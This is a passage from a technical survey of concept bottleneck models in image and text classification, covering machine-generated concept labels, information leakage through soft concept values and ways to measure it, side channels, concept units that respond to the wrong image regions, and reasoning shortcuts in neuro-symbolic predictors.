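In practice, d is useful for ranking datasets because computing it requires no concept labels from the task. Across all pairings of four synthetic image datasets, d correlated above 0.9 with the actual increase in concept error. The correlation was above 0.85 for CUB and Broden (a general collection of labelled images), though two datasets allow only four pairings.

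The method also assumes that λ is negligible because "stripes" means the same thing in both datasets. But the concept layer is linear and the backbone is fixed, so even with a shared meaning, there may be no single direction that picks out stripes on both zebras and sparrows.

### Systematic errors and random ones

Machine-made labels avoid this shift because they describe the task's own pictures, but some of them are wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when wrong labels lead to a wrong concept layer. After training on the machine's labels c̃, the gradient of the loss on the true labels c* is proportional to the average of

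(c̃(x) − c*(x)) · h(x)

over the pictures. If this average is zero for every latent coordinate, training on the true labels would have produced the same layer. It is zero if the labels are perfect, but also if the errors are unrelated to the latent vectors.

Suppose one latent coordinate is +1 for 50 photographs with reeds and −1 for 50 without, and a labeller wrongly marks 20 plain birds as striped. If ten of those birds are among reeds and ten aren't, the label error times the coordinate averages 0 over the 100 photographs. If all 20 are among reeds, the average is 0.2, and training gives the "striped chest" unit a false weight on reeds.

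Random flips don't meet the condition exactly, because flipping a 1 always lowers the label and flipping a 0 always raises it. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the best estimate for a bird that certainly has stripes is 0.75 instead of 1. That is still above one half, so the yes/no answer doesn't change.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested all this on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture. The task was to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes. They measured task accuracy both with a label predictor trained on the model's own concept values and with a fixed predictor that applies the correct rule for true concepts.

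| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Accuracy, trained predictor | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, the task's own pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects of which at least one has it | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
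| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image encoder used with text | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor solved the task almost perfectly in every row, so its accuracy did not reveal any problem. The model trained on abstract patterns would also have passed a test on held-out patterns, where its concept accuracy was 98%. Random noise did hardly any harm, but errors from the image-text models and the detector did a lot.

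Concept accuracy can also mislead. The detector rarely found these concepts, and its 85% accuracy probably reflects how often "absent" is the right answer. With the correct rule, its model was barely better than the 3% expected from guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared the learned concept directions with the true ones, but the model trained on randomly flipped labels had a similarity of only 0.02 despite its 98% concept accuracy, so this similarity is hard to interpret for models of this kind.

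One proposal is to measure how strongly label errors correlate with the latent coordinates. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. By this measure Grounding DINO would be the best choice, but its model did worst with the correct rule, so the size of the errors has to be considered too. Elements is a hard case for tools trained on natural photographs, since it shows geometric shapes on a white background, but the errors of all three tools were also significantly correlated with the latent coordinates on the first 50 CUB concepts.

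Schmalwasser and colleagues found random noise harmless, which seems to contradict Park and colleagues' finding that flipping 20% of the labels reduced a CBM's accuracy by almost a third. The difference probably comes from what each group trained. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted one linear layer to fixed latent vectors, and such a layer has little capacity to memorise individual wrong labels. Park and colleagues trained a large network on a few thousand bird photographs, which it can partly memorise along with their wrong labels.

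### Repairing machine labels with a few annotations

In May 2026, Debole and colleagues compared machine-generated and expert labels on four datasets and tested a compromise that needs only a few hundred annotated images. The compromise relies on the latent space of an image-text model, which often places similar images close together even when the model labels a particular concept incorrectly.

For each concept, a Gaussian process estimates the value for a new picture from the annotated pictures around it. The influence of an annotated picture at distance r is proportional to exp(−r²/2ρ²), where ρ is learned in training. With ρ = 1, a picture at distance 1 has a weight of 0.61, and one at distance 3 a weight of 0.01. The process also gives an uncertainty for each estimate, which is high where no annotated pictures are nearby. Debole and colleagues started with 40 annotated pictures and added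 60 in each of five rounds, requesting labels for the concepts with the highest uncertainty.

They measured concept and task performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, and averaged it over the possible answers. For a concept present in 20% of pictures, always answering "absent" scores about 0.44. In each cell, the first number is the concept score and the second is the task score.

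| Dataset | All pictures labelled by hand | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | 340 annotated pictures, CLIP latent space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured 3D shapes | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.57 / 0.96 | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.91 / 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.58 / 0.99 | 0.54 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.98 |
| Skin lesions | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| CUB birds | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.48 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.80 |

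On the datasets other than birds, the models trained on machine-generated labels were much worse at recognising the concepts than the model trained on hand labels. On the skin lesions, they did no better than always answering "absent". A few hundred annotations closed most of the gap. These covered 0.71% of the training pictures for the 3D shapes and 7% for the birds.

Part of the improvement comes from having correct labels. An ordinary CBM trained on 340 annotated pictures reached concept scores of 0.77, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.70, in the order of the table, beating the label-free model on every dataset. The Gaussian process isn't always necessary, since a plain linear classifier did as well or better on the faces and the skin lesions when Debole and colleagues used DINOv3's latent space. The bird result also benefits from the fact that CUB's labels are shared by all birds of a species. One annotated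 photograph can therefore supply the right values for its whole species, and 340 photographs are more than enough for one per species.

### What task accuracy shows about the concepts

Low task accuracy could come from an incomplete concept set, a poor encoder or a label predictor that is too simple. Training and testing a flexible label predictor on the true concept values rules out the encoder as the cause. If this predictor is still much less accurate than an unrestricted network, the concept set is probably incomplete. This test is unreliable on CUB because the concept labels identify the species.

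High task accuracy shows that the concept values carry enough information to predict the label, but not what that information is, because the label predictor can learn to use whatever the units contain. On the celebrity faces, the label-free model predicted the person's recorded gender better than the hand-labelled model did (0.99 against 0.96), even though its concept score was lower (0.58 against 0.77).

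Accuracy is more informative when the label predictor can't adapt to the encoder. A predictor trained on true concept values, as in independent training, performs poorly when the units deviate from those values. The correct rule in the Elements experiment exposed failures in the same way.

Checking the concept names directly requires pictures from the task whose concepts a person has labeled by looking at each picture. This check needs far fewer labels than training. With 100 randomly chosen photographs, the margin of error for a concept's accuracy is at most about ten percentage points. A rare concept needs more photographs, because 100 may contain only two or three birds that have it. An encoder that never detects the concept would then still appear 97% accurate.

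## Information leakage through the concept values

*Leakage* is the information that concept values carry beyond the true concept labels. It can occur even when a concept unit agrees with hand-made labels. A check against those labels compares only yes/no answers, so 0.91 and 0.97 count as the same answer, but in a soft model the label predictor receives the exact numbers.

### How 0.91 and 0.97 can encode a species

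Suppose the birder's list has shrunk to one concept, "striped chest", and both sparrow species have striped chests. The true value is 1 for every bird, so it reveals nothing about the species. Now suppose the encoder returns 0.97 for birds of species A and 0.91 for birds of species B, and the label predictor computes

s = 100·(striped chest) − 94

The score is 3 for A and −3 for B, so the model is always right. The birder reads "striped chest" beside both predictions.

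This arrangement lowers the joint training loss. If the encoder returned 0.97 for every bird, the concept loss would be 0.03, but f's predictions would be no better than chance and the task loss would be 0.69. With two different values, the average concept loss rises to 0.06 and the task loss falls to 0.05. The total drops from 0.72 to 0.11 if both losses count equally. With the weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss on the bird data, the increase in concept loss adds almost nothing to the total.

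In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez describe an example with two concepts, "fur" and "tail", that apply to both cats and dogs. If the encoder gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs, the label predictor can tell the animals apart by comparing the two probabilities.

Leakage also occurs when nothing in training rewards it. In sequential training, the encoder learns from the concept labels alone, before any label predictor exists. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder this way on handwritten digits, with the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". No image showed a 4 or a 5, so every true concept label was "no". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's probabilities for the two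 concepts. It reached 69% accuracy, while the true concept labels would have allowed only 50%. Marconato and colleagues discuss a version with 4s and 5s in the training images.

The probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it also contains some information about where the image lies among all the others. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the two units had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the first principal component of the images, the direction along which the images vary most. This component alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

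The same effect appeared in two artificial tasks. In one, each point in a plane belonged to one of three concepts, and the boundary between the two labels cut across the concepts. In the other, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers.

| Task | Training | Result with true concept labels | Result with the encoder's soft values |
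|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit, from "is a 4" and "is a 5" | Sequential | 50% (chance) | 69% |
| Points in a plane, three concepts | Sequential | 74.5% | 95.9% |
| Two of three numbers positive, one concept missing | Joint | 0.875 | 0.999 |

The last row gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the second task, the encoder picked the right concept for only 87.0% of points, yet its values predicted the label far better than perfectly accurate concept labels did. Replacing its unbounded outputs with sigmoid probabilities lowered task accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%. Both versions used the same concepts, so the accuracy partly reflected how the encoder transformed the input.

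In the third task, the missing information leaked into the two named units. Each predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent. Even when all three concepts were on the list, each unit predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67. The label predictor's weights also became misleading, making the first concept appear more important than it was in the true rule.

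### Measuring leakage in bits

The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses it to define two kinds of leakage. *Task leakage* means that a predicted concept reveals more about the label than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

*Inter-concept leakage* means that it reveals more about another concept than the true concept does:

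I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

In the sparrow example with one concept and equally common species, the true chest value gives 0 bits about the species, while the predicted value gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species. The example in which two units revealed the sign of the third number shows inter-concept leakage.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues turned these definitions into scores in 2025. As *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* states them, the scores are

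task leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

leakage between i and j = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)))

where H is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of a variable. The sparrow example has a task leakage of (1 − 0)/1 = 1.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure all the concepts together instead:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

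Leakage is the information about the label that the predicted concept values provide beyond what the true values provide. It can be estimated with two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together. Each classifier's average logarithmic loss on held-out examples estimates the entropy of the label given that classifier's inputs, and the leakage is the first loss minus the second. Overconfident probabilities would distort the losses, so each classifier's outputs are first rescaled to match its actual accuracy.

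They tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the concept values. In nearly all settings, the estimate fell as they reduced the leak, but its quality depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although information can't be negative. Negative estimates arise because the two classifiers make separate errors, and the second may fail to use the information in the concept values. In a preliminary test on jointly trained soft CBMs, also on artificial data, leakage fell as the weight on the concept loss rose.

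Both approaches can miss leakage. The scores of Parisini and colleagues examine one concept, or one pair, at a time. Suppose "fur" and "tail" both vary between 0.7 and 0.95 from picture to picture, but "fur" is always 0.01 higher than "tail" for cats and 0.01 lower for dogs. Neither value alone reveals much about the animal, so both task scores are close to zero, but the difference between the values identifies it every time. The subtraction used to compute the score can also hide a leak. A unit that lacks 0.2 bits of what its true concept reveals about the label, but adds 0.2 bits from elsewhere, scores zero.

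The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues avoids both problems, but it cannot exceed H(y | c), the uncertainty about the class that remains once the true concepts are known. On CUB with all 112 concepts, this bound is almost zero because the true concepts nearly always identify the species. The measure would therefore show almost no leakage on the most widely used dataset, whatever information the units contain.

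None of these scores separates extra information about the concept from extra information about something else. If species A has bolder chest stripes than species B, a unit that returns 0.97 for bold stripes and 0.91 for faint ones encodes only the chest, but in more detail than the yes/no label. It scores the same as a unit that responds to the beak. The scores also count information in the concept values whether or not f uses it.

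### Hard concepts and their costs

A threshold of one half turns both 0.91 and 0.97 into 1, which stops the leak in the sparrow example. Hard concepts can still leak in joint training, because the encoder can signal the species through the binary values by returning "no stripes" for some striped birds, though this introduces concept errors. The hard models of Havasi and colleagues avoid this because the label predictor learns from true concept values and so never learns to use such a code.

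Many yes/no concept values together can also reveal much about an image, even when every value is correct. Mahinpei and colleagues defined random yes/no concepts by cutting the space of digit images with random planes, then used them to predict whether the digit was odd or even. With two concepts, hard values gave 65.3% accuracy and soft values 71.6%. With 100 concepts, hard values gave 78.3% and soft values 92.4%. The accuracy of the hard values isn't necessarily a sign of leakage, because the true label of a random concept can itself be informative. The growing gap between soft and hard values is a better sign.

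According to Havasi and colleagues, hard models lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete or when the encoder predicts concepts separately although they depend on each other. Soft models can make up for both through leakage.

To handle dependence, they predict the concepts one after another:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

Suppose a blurry picture shows an animal with either fur or scales. The encoder first draws a value for "fur" and, if it is 1, can set the probability of "scales" to 0. The encoder has to sample the concepts in order, which is slower, and a user's correction requires a more elaborate sampling procedure.

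When the concept list is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, z, made of a few unnamed bits that the encoder predicts from the picture alongside the concepts. The label predictor, p(y | c, z), receives both. During training it receives the true values of c, so only z can learn to carry the missing information. They report that with these changes, hard models come close to leaky soft ones in accuracy, while predicting concepts much better and responding better to corrections.

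Mahinpei and colleagues also added an unnamed unit to their model that lacked the third concept, but trained everything jointly with soft values. The new unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the named units still predicted it with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. A separate unit for extra information doesn't keep that information out of the named units if the label predictor can also learn to read it from them.

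### Penalising leakage during training

Another approach keeps soft concepts and adds the leakage score to the loss. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, from March 2026, does this for models that read a picture together with a text. Mutual information is usually estimated by sorting values into bins, which provides no useful gradient. The model instead places a small bell curve on each concept value and adds the curves up to get a smooth estimate of how the values are distributed, overall and within each class. The penalty is the square of the task-leakage score without the cut-off at zero, so it also rises if a unit carries *less* information about the label than its true concept does.

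The label predictor also changes, from a weighted sum of the concepts to a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer, which passes each concept through a separate learned curve for each class and adds up the results. A reader can plot every curve. If a concept affects the label non-linearly, a weighted sum can't express this, and joint training may push the encoder to distort the concept values to compensate.

In tests on news articles, adding the penalty reduced the average task-leakage score from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. The concept "athletic performance" illustrates the change. Early in training, its values differed clearly between articles about food, music and technology, although none of these topics is closely related to athletics. Later in training, the three distributions became almost the same.

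The comparison with other models used four news topics and 15 of the CUB species:

| Model | News accuracy | News task leakage | Bird accuracy | Bird task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 98.5% | – | 91.3% | – |
| Independent CBM | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.032 |
| Label-free CBM | 98.1% | 0.388 | 69.8% | 0.063 |
| CBM with a side channel during training only | 98.3% | 0.377 | 70.2% | 0.029 |
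| CBM with leakage penalty and curves | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

On the news task, all the models were almost equally accurate, so leakage could have added little accuracy. On the more demanding bird task, the penalised model was 13 points more accurate than the independent one and leaked slightly less. It was still 12 points less accurate than the network without a bottleneck, even though the researchers had generated the text paired with each photograph from its attribute labels. With a larger backbone, the penalised model was again more accurate than the independent one (85.3% against 72.3%), but it leaked more (0.045 against 0.025).

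A low score is less convincing when training has minimised that same score, especially since it could miss a code spread over several units. The paper also has evidence from the news task that does not depend on the score. When the researchers replaced predicted concepts with true values, only the penalised model kept improving, while the model that used a side channel during training got worse.

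Other remedies limit the information the units can carry. Concept whitening removes correlations between units, but Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of three digit concepts from any of the whitened units, because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) divides the concepts of a frozen-backbone CBM among the branching points of a tree. Each decision then uses only a small subset of the concepts, which limits how much unrelated ones can contribute.

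Leakage can also help improve the concept list. If soft values predict the label much better than hard ones, Mahinpei and colleagues suggest revising the list with an expert, because the gap may mean that the concepts are irrelevant or too coarse. The birder might find that "striped chest" should be split into bold and faint stripes.

### Measuring reliance on a side channel

A side channel can restore most of the accuracy lost to an incomplete concept list, as it did in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' hybrid model on CIFAR-100. But even a side channel of eight unnamed bits has 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 200 CUB species its own. Users therefore need to know how much the prediction depends on the side channel.

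Havasi and colleagues measure how much of the relevant information the named concepts contain:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The score is 1 if the concepts contain all the information the picture gives about the label, and 0 if they contain none of it. In the earlier example of a sparrow list without the crest, the species has an entropy of 0.95 bits, and 0.41 bits remain unresolved given the other concepts, so the score is about 0.57.

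Estimating this score requires predictions without the side channel. To get them, Havasi and colleagues train a small extra network to estimate which values of z usually accompany a given list of concepts, then average the prediction over those values, so that the result depends on the picture only through the named concepts. Setting z to zero would not be enough, because zero also carries meaning.

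*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) calls this way of running a model its *bottleneck mode*. It derives a Sidechannel Independence Score from this mode and adds a training penalty for relying on the side channel. It also argues that encouraging a model to use its concepts more is a weaker goal than making it use the side channel less. For example, if the named concepts give a sparrow photograph a score of 0.8 and the side channel adds −1.0, the concepts contribute almost as much as the side channel, but the side channel still changes the prediction from A to B.

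*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures the share of importance instead:

concept share = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_y)

Here φ_c and φ_y are SAGE values, which estimate how much the concepts and the side channel each contribute to the model's predictive performance. If the concepts contribute 0.6 and the side channel 0.2, the concepts' share is 0.75. The paper controls this share with dropout, which randomly switches off side-channel units during training so that the model can't depend on them. More dropout raised the share. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the share fell below the paper's threshold for interpretability once about 40% of the concepts were missing. The share is an average over many predictions, so even when it is high, the side channel may have determined a particular one. These scores also don't show what information the side channel contains.

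### The case against leakage

Most researchers who study leakage consider it a defect, partly because it undermines explanations. The label predictor uses information that isn't in the concept names. Havasi and colleagues write that a user would need detailed knowledge of the encoder to understand why a small change in "fur" changes the prediction from cat to dog.

Leakage can also cause a user's accurate correction to make a prediction wrong. In the one-concept sparrow model, a bird of species B has a chest value of 0.91, and the model classifies it correctly. If the birder confirms that the chest is striped and sets the value to 1, the score becomes 100 − 94 = 6 and the prediction changes to A, because the correction erased the code for the species in the chest value.

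The third concern is safety. Leaked information can include accidental patterns in the training data that do not hold elsewhere, such as reeds in the background of one species' images. Leaky models may also respond badly to corrections when conditions change.

### The case for benign leakage

In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this view has the wrong goal. Concept lists in practice are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every property a task will need. A model without leakage or a side channel can't use what the list leaves out. When Espinosa Zarlenga removed concepts from CUB, models that limit leakage, such as independently trained CBMs, lost more accuracy than leakier ones.

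Most of the paper's experiments use 22 concepts from CUB, drawn from 7 of its 28 attribute groups. An independent CBM predicted the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model, which added 500 unnamed units to the 22 named ones, reached 73.3%. The two models recognised the concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.94.

*Benign* leakage, in the paper's definition, has to meet two conditions. Each concept's representation must have a part C̄ᵢ that a correction replaces and a residual part Rᵢ that it leaves alone. With R for all the residual parts together, the conditions are

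I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)  (sufficiency)

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)  (localisation)

where the subscript −i means all the concepts except i. Sufficiency requires the residual to contain everything about the label that the concept list misses. In the sparrow example without the crest, that is 0.41 bits. Localisation requires the replaceable part to add as much about the label as the true concept would. If the residual also contained the eyebrow colour, the eyebrow unit would add nothing, and correcting it might have no effect.

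The paper encourages sufficiency with an extra loss: the task loss when every named concept has its true value. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by making the residual more informative about what the concepts leave out. Independent training is the extreme case, in which the label predictor learns only from this loss.

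Localisation is too hard to optimise directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it emerges anyway, because using the supplied concept values is simpler for the network than encoding the same information a second time. In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without a concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its units with true concept values when computing the extra loss. The units learned to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the species predictions.

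The extra loss also determined which leaky models stayed correctable on the incomplete list:

| Model | Do corrections help without the extra loss? | With it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model with random corrections in training | Yes | Not needed |
| Hybrid with few unnamed units | Yes | Not needed |
| Joint CBM that passes logits | Hardly or not at all | Yes |
| Hybrid with 500 unnamed units | Hardly or not at all | Yes |
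| Concept embedding model without random corrections | Hardly or not at all | Yes |

Random corrections during training have a similar effect to the extra loss, which explains the first row. On CUB with all 112 concepts, all of these models responded to corrections even without the extra loss, though some only weakly.

The extra loss did not solve the sparrow problem, in which the leaked information is in the same concept value that a correction overwrites. On a set of animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes, joint CBMs with sigmoid outputs and the extra loss started out more accurate than independent ones, but the first corrections made them less accurate.

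These experiments refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they don't address the safety concern. Espinosa Zarlenga considers that concern legitimate, while regarding learning from accidental patterns as a general problem with neural networks.

### Leakage and the guarantee of faithfulness

Espinosa Zarlenga also disputes that leakage makes models less interpretable, and argues that most such claims can't be tested because they rest on no agreed definition. As evidence, the paper compared the label predictors' five largest weights for each species in the hybrid and in the independent CBM. On average, 4.31 of the five belonged to the same concepts, about as many as for two independent CBMs trained from different random starts (4.45). The average was only 2.01 when the hybrid was trained without the extra loss.

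This shows that the two models rank the named concepts similarly, but not that the named concepts decide the hybrid's predictions. If five named concepts contribute 2 points each and 500 unnamed units contribute 0.05 each, the top five are all named concepts, but the unnamed units contribute 25 points in total and the named concepts only 10. The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed units matter. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected, even though the independent CBM then had all the information in the concept labels.

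The completeness of a concept explanation can be tested with the conditional mutual information I(Ŷ; X | Ĉ). This is zero in a strict bottleneck, where the concept values determine the prediction. In the hybrid, two photographs with identical values for all 22 named concepts can receive different predictions, so it is above zero if Ĉ includes only the named concepts. By this standard, the hybrid's concept explanation is incomplete.

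The paper replies that an incomplete concept list prevents any model, leaky or not, from fully explaining its predictions. This confuses the prediction with the true label. An independent CBM with 22 concepts can't account for what makes a bird a particular species, so it is often wrong. But its concept values and weights fully explain its predictions, including the mistaken ones. The hybrid gains 26 points of accuracy but loses this property.

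Contrary to the usual argument against it, leakage does not always make an explanation unfaithful. If the one-concept sparrow model displays 0.97 and the formula for s, the birder sees exactly what the computation used, so the explanation is faithful. The failure is in concept alignment, because "striped chest" is a misleading name for a number that encodes the species. The explanation becomes incomplete if the birder sees less than f receives, such as a rounded "yes" instead of 0.97.

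Leakage inside a named unit is therefore harder for a user to deal with than a declared side channel, because the birder cannot tell how much of the 0.97 concerns the chest and how much concerns the species. With the design of Havasi and colleagues, a program can compute each prediction twice, once with the side channel and once in bottleneck mode. If the two predictions agree, the named concepts would have been enough. If they differ, the birder knows that something outside the list changed the prediction and can look at the photograph again.

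## Concepts detected from the wrong evidence

A concept unit can return the right value without responding to the concept, like the "striped chest" unit that responded to reeds. A unit can also respond to a different concept, for example if every bird with a striped chest in the birder's photographs also has a warm eyebrow. Leakage adds information to a concept value, but this fault can leave the value correct. It becomes apparent when a bird has stripes but no warm eyebrow, or when someone covers the chest and the unit's output stays the same.

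### Saliency maps and erased bills

A saliency map is a post-hoc picture of how strongly each pixel affects an output. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made such maps for single concept units of CBMs trained on CUB. Their main method, integrated gradients, blends random noise into the photograph step by step and adds up each pixel's effect across the steps. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three methods they tried highlighted the leg for "leg colour".

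Jointly and independently trained models gave similar maps. The task loss can't be the only cause, because an independently trained encoder isn't trained on it. CUB's concept labels probably contribute, since they are assigned by species and can mark features that a photograph doesn't show. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found that the maps for a Le Conte's sparrow's brown upperparts, striped breast and short bill resembled each other.

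These maps are weak evidence because post-hoc explanations can be unstable, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. Changing the picture is a more direct test. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) erased the bill from a CUB photograph. The model still predicted concepts for the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence, and two of these predictions remained highly confident even with the whole head erased.

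### Changing the rest of the picture

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran such tests systematically. They define a concept's *local region* as the smallest part of the picture from which someone could determine the concept. Changes outside this region should not affect the concept's unit.

One of their tests keeps the local region fixed and searches for the change elsewhere that moves the unit's output most:

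max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|, over all x′ that match x inside the local region of concept j

They applied it to artificial pictures with a triangle or a square at each position. The shapes were independent, so one could not be predicted from another, and every model recognised all of them correctly. Changes outside the local region still shifted the outputs, which range from 0 to 1, by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. But the search can produce pictures unlike anything in the data, so it shows how much a unit's output can change, not what evidence the unit normally uses.

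A milder test blacks out part of the picture, and the table gives the average change in a unit's output. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes, and its concepts are the objects in them.

| Pictures | Model | Concept's own region covered | Another concept's region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
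| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The ordinary CBM mostly used the right region on the artificial shapes, although it got the worst possible result on the search test. On the birds, it hardly mattered which part the researchers covered. The model still predicted the tail's colour when the researchers blacked out the tail, and Raman and colleagues attribute this to the visible head and body.

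Small changes are partly expected on CUB because most of its concept labels are "absent", and a unit that correctly predicts no red tail shouldn't change when the tail is covered. This doesn't explain why covering an unrelated part had almost as much effect as covering the relevant one.

Raman and colleagues suggest that concept embedding models may reduce the problem, since they did better on the search test (0.72 against 1.00). But in the covering test on the artificial shapes, the concept embedding model reacted almost as strongly to the wrong shape as to the right one.

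### How correlated concepts produce the fault

The ordinary CBM used the right region when the concepts were independent and often didn't on the birds, whose attributes go together. Raman and colleagues derived how accurate a unit can be if it uses only *other* concepts as clues. Suppose there are s clues, each present in at least a share β of the pictures, and each predicting the concept correctly with probability at least 1 − α. The error can then be as low as

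α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten clues that are each 98% reliable and present in 30% of pictures, this is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or just under 5%. The second term is the share of pictures without any clue, and it is correct only if the clues occur independently, since ten clues that always appeared together would be no better than one. Still, each CUB concept has 111 others that could serve as clues.

Heidemann and colleagues varied the correlation directly in computer-generated scenes of two to four shapes, making a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) appear together more and more often. They then tested the networks on scenes without this correlation. The networks continued to recognise the torus, but their accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation when there was less training data. When the two shapes always appeared together in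 training, the networks were right about the torus in 99.5% of the test scenes and about the icosphere in 43.1%, no better than chance. Heidemann and colleagues think the torus is easier to learn because its shape is distinctive.

Accuracy also fell on other concepts. When cubes always appeared with toruses, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77.2%, although cylinders were correlated with neither. Cubes and cylinders look somewhat alike, so the network may normally learn features that help it detect both. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on cylinders by 21 points.

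None of this showed up on an ordinary test set, because it had the same correlations as the training data. Heidemann and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a unit's accuracy on pictures that contain both or neither of two concepts with its accuracy on pictures that contain exactly one. On CUB, the gap was largest for the most strongly correlated pairs of concepts.

Giving more weight in the loss to scenes with only one of the two shapes raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. This works only if the training data includes such scenes. If stripes and warm eyebrows always occur together, no weighting of the labels can determine which of them the "striped chest" unit learns.

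### Reasoning shortcuts

Concepts are even less likely to take their intended meanings when the training data doesn't label them. In a *neuro-symbolic predictor*, a neural network estimates the concepts and a hand-written logical rule computes the final label from them. These models are usually trained only on the final labels, in the hope that the rule will force the concepts to take their intended meanings.

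*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. In its example, a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should. But if an ambulance reuses these concepts with an extra rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, it will not stop for pedestrians in an emergency.

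The smallest example has two concepts and the rule y = c₁ XOR c₂, which gives 1 if exactly one of them is present. Suppose the encoder inverts both concepts:

| True c₁, c₂ | Correct label | Inverted c₁, c₂ | Label from inverted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

One encoder gets every concept value wrong, but the model still predicts every label correctly. The task loss is the same as with the correct encoder, so training on labels can't favour the correct one.

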